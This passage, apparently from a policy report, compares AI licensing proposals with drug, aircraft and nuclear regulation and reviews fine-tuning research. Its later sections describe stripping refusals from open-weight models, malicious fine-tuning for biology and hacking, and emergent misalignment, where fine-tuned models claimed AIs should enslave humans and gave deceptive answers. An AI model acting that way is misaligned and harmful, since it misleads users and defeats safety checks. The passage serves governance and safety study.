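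The agency would also hold every leading company's trade secrets. Salvador proposes restricting access to them and making officials wait before taking a job with a developer.

Of the five problems, the requirements and the tests look hardest to solve. Money and legal powers would help with secret deployment and delay, and officials can revise a threshold. But if the requirements are incomplete or the tests are poor, the agency could follow its procedure correctly and still certify a dangerous model, and the public would trust the certificate.

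### Notice and review under S. 5616

Salvador thinks that even a weak approval requirement, with officials taking a company's records on trust, would lead companies to test more. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, has a requirement of roughly this strength, but it doesn't require approval before training. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bipartisan bill in December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

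The bill covers models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations and are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. A new office in the Department of Commerce would design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Before deploying a covered model, the developer would have to run the test, notify the office and submit the results. The head of the office, an under secretary, could then open a review and would have 90 days from accepting the notice to complete it. The under secretary could prohibit deployment if they found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security.

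A developer that received a prohibition would be entitled to an explanation. It could ask for a second review, which would get priority, or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Either would take up to 90 days. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The developer has to produce the evidence, but the model may be released unless officials find that the risk is too high. The bill doesn't expressly forbid deployment during a review, so a developer could apparently give notice and publish the weights the next day, leaving the under secretary 90 days to consider a model that anyone could already download. The bill lets the secretary of commerce set timelines for the developer's duties, and a rule requiring notice 90 days before release might have closed this gap.

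The bill's test would measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without access to any covered model. So a developer couldn't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival above the threshold. But help from models below the threshold could count towards the baseline. As small models got better at biology or hacking, the baseline would rise, and a large model would seem to add less.

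S. 5616 counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, so they would also have to go through the federal test before publishing their modified version. The bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, which excludes internal use. It also forbids the office from requiring tests for any risk beyond the five listed, so the review would not test whether a model might escape human control.

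### Powers to block, and who has to go to court

Several proposals rely on a blocking power instead. Salvador argues that a regulator able to order recalls is an approval regulator "in all but name", since companies will want to know its opinion before they launch. That is plausible for a model on a company's own servers, but a company could defeat the power entirely by publishing the model's weights before the regulator acts.

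The 2026 proposals differ mainly in who has to go to court and what happens to the model in the meantime. Under the September Senate draft, the government could block a model, and the company would then have to challenge the decision in court. Stan reports that the draft would also create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. No text had been published, and the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

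Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico revealed in October, would let officials block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an AFP report. Officials would need to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would also have to be foreseeable and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

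Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically assess the companies and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This is a weak safeguard, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client even if the fee is fixed.

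The draft's main weakness is its requirement that harm be imminent. Someone who used a model to develop a biological weapon might need months of laboratory work, and someone modifying an open-weight model might take as long to remove its safeguards. The harm could therefore be foreseeable on the day of release but not become imminent until the weights were on thousands of computers.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. Other safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

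*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials issue an emergency order to halt a model's development, internal use or release, or to withdraw the model from service. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court took longer than a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

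This emergency power would back up ordinary supervision. The blueprint covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework that met federal standards and stated when the developer would stop development or deployment. Government examiners would test its models and inspect its practices. If private evaluators later took over some of this work, their fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit the share of an evaluator's income from any one developer. Both rules would reduce the conflict of interest in Anthropic's draft.

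In the blueprint, ARI also wants further development or deployment to halt when the adequacy of a safety measure is in dispute, until the parties resolve it. This provision may matter more than the emergency power. The developer would have to wait while the question was unresolved, as it does under licensing. ARI doesn't specify who may raise a dispute or how long one can last. If an examiner's objection were enough, the government could stop a model for weeks without going to court.

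| Proposal | If officials do nothing | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | The developer may not train or release a covered model | The developer must justify its plan, then show that the model meets every requirement |
| S. 5616 | The developer may release the model after testing it and giving notice | The developer supplies results; officials must find the risk insufficiently mitigated |
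| Senate draft | The developer may release the model | The government needs evidence for a block; the company has to challenge it in court |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer may release the model | The government must first persuade a judge that catastrophe is imminent |
| ARI blueprint | The developer may proceed if it meets federal standards | The government must persuade a court to extend an emergency order; a disputed safety measure means a halt |

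### Licensing the people who use AI

Some advocates would license users instead of models. Under one proposal for an "AI driver's licence", anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would first have to take a course and pass an exam. Together these might take five to twelve hours. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, and independent organisations would issue the licences. AI companies would have to check that their customers had a licence. The burden of proof would be on the applicant, who would only have to show some knowledge of safe and ethical use.

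The proposal leaves out background checks to keep the licence cheap and quick to get. The licence would therefore do more to prevent careless harm than deliberate harm, since someone planning a cyberattack could still pass the exam. According to the proposal, Switzerland does the opposite with firearms, checking applicants' backgrounds without requiring safety training.

The licence would apply to systems in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act. That category depends largely on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants, so it might not cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. Enforcement also relies on a company controlling access to the model, so nobody would check for a licence when a user ran or fine-tuned downloaded weights at home.

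### Filing in China and permission in India

China has required companies to clear public AI services with the authorities since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, filing works as approval, and companies wait for the regulator to accept a filing before they launch. The burden of proof is on the provider. The measures exempt research, development and internal use that involve no service to the public in China, so the filing system does not require authorisation to train a model.

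Under a technical standard from February 2024, for example, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them political or social. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. These requirements are as specific as Salvador wants, but they mostly measure what a chatbot says, which is much easier to test than whether a model could help carry out an attack.

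A product that directly calls a model already on file can go through a lighter process, registering with a local office of the regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing and 105 products had registered. A government can evidently process hundreds of applications if it keeps the tests simple and lets later products rely on an earlier approval. But because the lighter process is for products that use the filed model directly, it's unclear whether a company that has fine-tuned the model qualifies. The system also covers only services offered in China, so it doesn't apply to someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model's weights and alters them.

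India's attempt lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory requiring platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still under test. The burden was on the platform, but the advisory didn't specify what evidence would satisfy officials or how soon they had to reply. Start-ups protested, and a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and telling platforms to label unreliable models instead.

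## Drug, aircraft and nuclear licensing as models

Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants have had decades to work out what evidence to demand, and people who want to license AI often cite them. Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that his top priority was a safety review like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, found 43 submissions to a single US government inquiry that mentioned the agency as an inspiration. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) draw on aviation for certification, drug regulation for step-by-step control of development, and nuclear power for accident prevention.

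### Drugs: trials in stages

A company with a new drug tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the FDA for permission to try it on people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to this stage, the application must include toxicity data, manufacturing details, plans for the trials and information about the people running them. Officials have 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold, for example because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. Holds are rare. The trials then have three phases:

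| Phase | Participants | Usual length | What researchers want to know | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable dose and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, and how to design the larger trials | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, and its rarer side effects | 25 to 30% |

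Only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter the first phase get through the third (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.30). Most drugs therefore drop out before the FDA has to decide whether to approve them for sale.

To apply for FDA approval, a drug company needs data from two large controlled trials. In a controlled trial, some patients get the drug and a comparable group doesn't, so researchers can separate the drug's effects from what would have happened anyway. According to Biotility, a University of Florida website, nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when the FDA approves it. The agency therefore keeps monitoring drugs after they reach the public.

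The FDA acquired these powers largely in response to disasters. A 1906 law banned interstate trade in adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but companies could still sell a drug without testing it. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress, which had failed to pass stronger bills for most of the decade, gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. In the 1960s the agency refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for pregnant women that caused deformities in an estimated 20,000 children worldwide. A 1962 law then required companies to provide substantial evidence that a new drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe.

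### Aircraft: approval of a design

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, and to get one it must show that its factory can build every copy to that design.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the certification process into seven phases. Early on, the agency establishes the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. (Salvador borrowed the term for the two-stage AI scheme in *Certified Safe*.) If the existing rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The applicant then proposes a test, analysis, inspection or simulation to show compliance with each rule. Before the FAA oversees flight tests, its inspectors check that the prototype matches the design, so that the test results apply to that design.

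According to the FAA, a new aircraft type takes 5 to 9 years to certify. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, test pilots and other specialists. The agency also lets manufacturers' employees carry out some of the checks, as aviation regulators have done since the 1920s. This creates a conflict of interest, and since 2022 these manufacturers have had to investigate and report any allegation that someone interfered with the employees doing the checks.

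Mark and Scher trace the FAA's creation to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon, the deadliest aviation accident up to then. The collision explains less about aircraft certification, because a mid-air collision is mainly a failure to keep aircraft apart, and the practice of delegating safety work was already decades old. Certification also isn't the only reason for aviation's safety record. The risk of dying in an accident fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and the Ada Lovelace Institute attributes this partly to the industry's habit of recording incidents and learning from them.

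### Nuclear plants: permission to build and permission to run

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants in the US. According to Mark and Scher, a company must meet the requirements for both a construction permit and an operating licence, and the plant must include features to prevent accidents. The construction permit depends on the plans and the site, and the operating licence depends on the finished plant.

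Nuclear power is an exception to Mark and Scher's observation that governments tend to act after a catastrophe. Congress required licences when it opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, before any commercial plant had had an accident. The atomic bomb had already shown what the technology could do. Supporters of early AI licensing could reasonably cite this precedent, although they have no comparably clear demonstration of the danger.

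A reactor's construction permit resembles approval to train a model, and its operating licence resembles approval to release it. But a partly trained model is already a working file that a thief could use, so an AI regulator has to address security throughout training. A nuclear regulator can leave many of the worst dangers until the fuel arrives, because an unfinished reactor without fuel is of no use to a thief.

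As AI equivalents of accident prevention features, Mark and Scher recommend keeping the computers disconnected from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying the weights out. These measures make sense inside a laboratory but are impossible to maintain once the weights are openly released.

### Changing a product that already has approval

The closest parallel to regulating fine-tuning is regulating changes to products that a regulator has already approved. In aviation, the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) responded to a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with several changes to earlier designs.

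US rules classify changes to an aircraft's design as minor or major. According to *Changes to Type Certificates* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The FAA can approve minor changes by a simplified method, before seeing any supporting data. All other changes are major, and the applicant must show that the change and every area it affects comply with the rules.

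The eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates* requires anyone who makes a major change to someone else's certified product to apply for a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a company that develops new wing tips to save fuel. The company has to test how the wing tips affect the whole aircraft, since a part that is safe by itself might make the aircraft unsafe. Once it has the certificate, it can give others written permission to make the same alteration. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine substantially the whole design, the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the applicant to apply for a new type certificate.

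The FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates* also describes two lighter kinds of certificate. A "one-only" certificate covers a single aircraft, identified by its serial number, and a "non-interference" certificate covers convenience features that the safety rules don't require.

The aviation rules on significant changes seem especially useful for AI. If a change is significant, the altered product must usually meet today's standards instead of the older ones under which the original was certified. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Suppose a regulator approved a model partly because it refused to help with chemical weapons. Training away the refusals might take very little computing, but it would be a significant change because that assumption would no longer hold. Improving the model's Portuguese might take a hundred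 times as much computing and leave every assumption intact. AI rules for modified models could use this test alongside, or instead of, a measure of how much work the modifier did.

The FAA also considers each change together with the relevant earlier ones. Without this rule, a manufacturer could turn one aircraft into another through a series of changes, none of them significant on its own. A model could be transformed in the same way if ten people fine-tuned it in succession.

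The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a system can fail. The FAA treated the MAX as a major change to the previous generation of 737s and issued an amended type certificate in March 2017. A flawed flight control system played a central part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. FAA experts had tested that system in flight, and certification had taken about five years, as long as for some completely new types, so the process was not especially hasty. But amended certificates usually take less time, 3 to 5 years, which gives manufacturers good reason to present a new aircraft as a version of an old one. The Ada Lovelace Institute also cites the MAX as an example of a company underreporting changes to avoid costs such as pilot retraining. A modifier that had to describe its own changes to an AI regulator would be similarly tempted to underreport them, and with thousands of modifiers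 the regulator could check few of the descriptions.

A company that wants to sell a generic drug, a copy of a brand-name medicine, must show that it is equivalent to the original. In the US, for example, the generic must have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. A company that alters a drug already on sale in the EU or the UK can make minor changes by notifying the authorities, but it needs approval for changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. Williams and colleagues suggest that anyone who modifies an AI model could similarly have to show that their version meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, and that major modifications could need fresh approval.

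The comparison with generics is weaker than it looks, because a regulator can learn much less from comparing two models' weights than from comparing two pills. If a chemist establishes that two pills contain the same quantity of the same substance, that is good evidence that they will have similar effects. But a small change to a model's weights can alter how it answers one kind of dangerous question while leaving almost everything else the same. The regulator would have to compare how the models behave, and would again have to rely on tests.

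Medical device regulation offers a better model for companies that keep updating their own software. The developer can submit a predetermined change control plan listing the changes it expects to make after approval. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without asking again, although a new use needs a new approval. An AI company could use a similar plan for routine updates to a model on its own servers. The FDA also has a faster route for devices that resemble one already on the market. Reviewers have found "predicate creep" in this route, where each device resembles the one before it but the latest differs greatly from the first. The FAA's rule on earlier changes is meant to prevent the same problem in aircraft.

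Chemical and food regulators put more of the responsibility on the original supplier. EU suppliers of certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs, such as ammonium nitrate, must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents such as a licence, and report suspicious transactions. US makers of food additives must give directions that keep food producers within safe limits. EU food businesses must know who supplied a product and who bought it, so that officials can trace contamination in both directions. Williams and colleagues see parallels for AI in vetting people who want to modify a model significantly, setting limits for safe modification, and requiring modifiers to keep records of the original model and their changes.

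Vetting buyers of ammonium nitrate works partly because each buyer has a limited amount. A legitimate buyer who passes a sack to a bomb-maker has one sack fewer and has to return to the supplier for more. Model weights can be copied without limit, so one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to defeat the vetting, as Meta found with LLaMA. Vetting is much more promising when customers fine-tune a model on the original developer's servers.

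### What AI could take from the FDA

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose AI models mainly with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. It found the models at least as complex as these devices, and more novel. Its central idea is that an approval point should come after a risk can be identified but before it can spread. For a drug or device, harm usually begins when the product reaches patients, so the FDA can step in just before sale. The risks of a general-purpose model may come from its training data, how a company releases it, or a product someone else builds with it, so the regulator can't check for all of them at one point.

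The institute therefore recommends approval at two stages. A regulator would approve the model just before it became widely available, and the developer would have to prove that it was safe. Existing regulators would then approve its use in high-risk settings. An electricity regulator, for instance, could review a product that used an approved model more quickly, but would still check how the product behaved in a power system.

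Standards for general-purpose models are still immature, so the institute would begin with fairly light approval conditions and strong transparency requirements, then tighten the conditions as officials learned. This is realistic and resembles how the FDA's powers grew. But the first models through the process would get a certificate from a regulator that didn't yet know what to require. It would be safer to call that stage registration until the standards existed.

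The institute also wants an equivalent of clinical trials, in which a small group such as vetted researchers would use a model before the public did. Developers would have to document foreseeable modifications, and companies that host downloadable models would have to withdraw harmful ones.

The institute's paper also describes the FDA's weaknesses. The agency judges products in narrow contexts and is less good at detecting harm to society as a whole. A clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. The FDA also depends on outside experts, and about a quarter of its advisory committee members had a conflict of interest over a five-year period. An AI regulator would be even more dependent at first, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies it would oversee. The institute proposes funding the regulator as generously as those in other dangerous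 industries, partly through mandatory fees. For comparison, Britain's nuclear regulator has around 700 staff and £90 million a year.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, is more sceptical about approving general-purpose models. It thinks FDA methods work best for particular applications, where officials can test whether a product is safe and effective for its purpose. For the underlying models, it sees "potentially intractable challenges", such as identifying every possible harm in advance. It suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks across a whole system, may be a better guide. Experience supports its view of particular applications, as the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that used AI by May 2024.

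The main disagreement is over whether officials can list the harms in advance. They can't do this for every use of a general-purpose model, but they can for a few severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, that matter whatever the product. Approval of the model itself therefore seems suited to a short list of severe risks, while approval of applications seems suited to everything else. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also discusses the FDA comparison.

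### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Frontier models, like airliners, have few makers, and these are easy to find because they need enormous data centres. A regulator could visit all of them in a month. Many more people modify models, but their numbers alone need not make licensing unworkable. The FAA handles a constant stream of aircraft alterations by spending little time on minor ones, and an AI regulator could ignore most fine-tuning. Detection is a harder problem, because people can fine-tune a downloaded model without anyone noticing, whereas modifying an airliner requires a hangar and an aircraft with a serial number.

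AI has fewer agreed measures of harm than medicine. The FDA and a developer agree in advance which outcomes a trial will measure, such as the reduction in major cardiac events for a device that holds open a blocked artery. They can also weigh harm against benefit for the same patients, which is why the FDA will approve a drug with severe side effects if it does enough good. A general-purpose model may help one person write a eulogy and another break into a hospital's computers, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. This doesn't rule out licensing, but it changes how a regime should be designed. A certificate could cover only named dangers, and should make clear that it gives no assurance about any others.

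Whether the tests predict what will happen in use is more troublesome. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients:

(1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 volunteers. This calculation assumes that the volunteers resemble future patients, which a well-run trial can more or less arrange, but it works badly for deliberate misuse of a model. Suppose testers ask a model 3,000 questions and get no dangerous answers. An attacker can try 10,000 versions of a question and, if 1 in 1,000 succeeded, would get about ten dangerous answers. The attacker's questions also won't resemble the testers' questions, because the attacker, unlike a patient taking a drug, is looking for whatever the testers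 missed.

If a model runs on a company's servers, a regulator can compensate for uncertainty about its safety by requiring a gradual release and close monitoring. The FDA similarly accepts more uncertainty in medical software than in drugs because it monitors the software continuously. Neither gradual release nor monitoring works once a model's weights are public, which supports the higher standard of proof that *Certified Safe* sets for open release.

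AI models also change more often than drugs or aircraft. A pill that the FDA approved last year contains the same substance today, but an AI company may update its model every few weeks. Change control plans would handle many of these updates, but the pace is a harder problem. Even amending an aircraft certificate takes years, and Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A regulator would have to decide in weeks, with less evidence than the FAA expects, or review only the largest changes.

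The comparison fails for open-weight models because they are so cheap to copy. A drug's formula may be public, but a company still needs a factory and a supply of ingredients for every batch. Building a nuclear plant takes several years and billions of dollars, even with a complete set of plans. Officials can find the factory or the building site. A person with a model's weights already has the finished product and can make another copy for almost nothing.

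Free copying also rules out recall, which the other regimes rely on when an approval turns out to have been a mistake. The FDA can have a drug withdrawn from pharmacies. When the FAA finds that an aircraft needs a design change to correct an unsafe condition, the certificate holder must submit one for approval and then make the details available to every operator. A company that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over both regimes because it can correct the model for every user at once. With open weights, the original developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Hosting sites can remove their copies, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends, but this only makes the model harder to find.

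## What fine-tuning can change in a released model

How strictly a government should regulate modifiers depends on how much more harmful they can make a model that is already public. Fine-tuning can make a model more capable, weaken its safeguards, or change its behaviour in ways the modifier didn't intend. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

### Why a little training can change behaviour

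A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, its initial training on trillions of tokens of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Much shorter training then teaches the model how to use what it knows, for instance to answer a question instead of continuing it, and to refuse certain requests. A model trained to refuse to explain how a poison works may therefore still contain that information.

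Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that pretraining set. A few thousand examples that all encourage the same change, such as a ruder tone, can shift the model's habits, but they do little to make it forget chemistry or French. Similarly, a manager can take a minute to tell an employee to stop talking to journalists, and the employee still knows everything about the company.

The amount of computing can be tiny. Suppose someone fine-tunes the example model, with its 200 billion active parameters, on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all:

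6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^6) = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP

The original training took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 33 million times as much as fine-tuning on three million tokens. That many tokens is roughly the length of 25 novels. It is too little text to teach a model a new science, but plenty to change how the model responds to people.

### Making a model more capable

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured cheap improvements by asking how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. If an improved model trained with compute C performs as well as an unimproved model trained with compute C′, then:

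compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The model then scored higher than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so fine-tuning improved the small model's scores more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the small model's original training.

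Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, 1% of which is $500,000. The cheapest fine-tuning cost less than 0.01%, which for GPT-4 would be less than $5,000.

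The fivefold figure covers fine-tuning along with better prompts, scaffolding, and generating many answers and picking the best, some of which involve no further training. The gains are also often confined to one kind of task. One team fine-tuned a model on scientific papers, at about 10% of the original training cost, and got a gain of more than 67 on hard mathematics problems but only about 5 on easier ones. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

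Even so, their results complicate the use of compute thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the 10^26 threshold in several US bills, and a modifier adds 1%. The total, 3.03 × 10^25 FLOP, is still below the threshold, but if the gain is 5, the model performs on the relevant task like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures would start below the level of capability considered dangerous, to leave room for later improvements.

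OpenAI ran a more direct test in 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million. The fine-tuned model did much better than the original on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Overall it scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available.

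OpenAI was testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. But it used its best training methods, so most attackers would probably have done no better. The result is now dated because open-weight models have improved. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, they tend to lag the best closed models by only several months, so someone modifying one in late 2026 starts from something far more capable than gpt-oss. A small gain matters much more if the released model is already close to being dangerous. The *Consensus* therefore calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning.

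Cost still limits who can do this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing and expertise even to run. It concludes that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring about lone criminals, but not about governments or large criminal organisations.

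### Weakening safeguards, on purpose or by accident

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment commissioned by the British government, found that people can get around the best current safeguards with simple modifications to a model, and that there are fundamental limits to how well developers can protect open-weight models. Removing a model's refusals leaves its underlying knowledge intact, so whoever does it gains access to any dangerous abilities the original developer left in the model. Removing refusals is much cheaper than teaching a model new abilities, and is probably the more serious problem.

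Modifiers can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own letters might publish a version that writes better letters but is also more likely to help with a crime. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that standard tests often miss such changes, so the clinic might never find out.

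### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a strange accident that came to light in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks. In every example, the user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it.

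As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and harmful advice. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile, deceptive or otherwise contrary to what its developers wanted. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same fine-tuning. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

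The researchers ran several control experiments to find the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. The researchers hypothesize that the apparent intent matters. A model trained to slip flaws into a user's code seems to learn something like "I am malicious", and applies it elsewhere. Other teams have proposed that pretraining leaves a model able to imitate many characters, including nasty ones, and that narrow fine-tuning makes it act like one of the nasty ones. Researchers haven't settled on an explanation.

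Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they didn't show the general hostility of the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit requests for harm, so a regulator that tested modified models only for refusals could pass one that had become broadly malicious.

Other researchers found the same effect with training data other than code. Models they trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

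### How often it happens

Later studies confirm that the effect exists but suggest it is much less general. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but noted that the original team chose its eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6% instead of 20%.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random settings. The insecure code made only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, significantly more misaligned both times. It did so once for three others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a separate study of open-weight models in which the rate of misalignment was well under 1%.

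The widest comparison so far is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of data and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They measured how far fine-tuning moved each model towards the worst possible rate:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

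If a model deceived people in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, the shift would be the increase of 0.20 divided by the largest possible increase, 0.80, which is 0.25. Averaged over all the data and behaviours, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed, so the bad answers caused the shift.

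The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, were the least affected. This is encouraging but uncertain, because Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. Qwen3.8-27B also has an unusual design, which may have made their fine-tuning less effective. Gemma-4-31B had a low average shift of 0.079 but a shift of 0.425 on deception. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, also became less competent, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

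The studies also disagree about whether model size matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect mainly in the largest models, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. This may be partly because Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion parameters and used many kinds of data besides code. When they trained their models on insecure code and asked the original eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. But their broader tests of the same models found a shift towards discrimination of 0.18, which a regulator relying on the eight questions would have missed.

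Small details of the data can also matter. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after just a few good examples, but the recovery depended largely on how long the answers in those examples were.

Schreiber and Goldstein think modifiers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training earlier. The models in their study had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before broader misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping in time preserved at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues, who followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training, were more doubtful that early stopping would work. The method also requires modifiers to test for misalignment several times during training, which many hobbyists probably wouldn't do.

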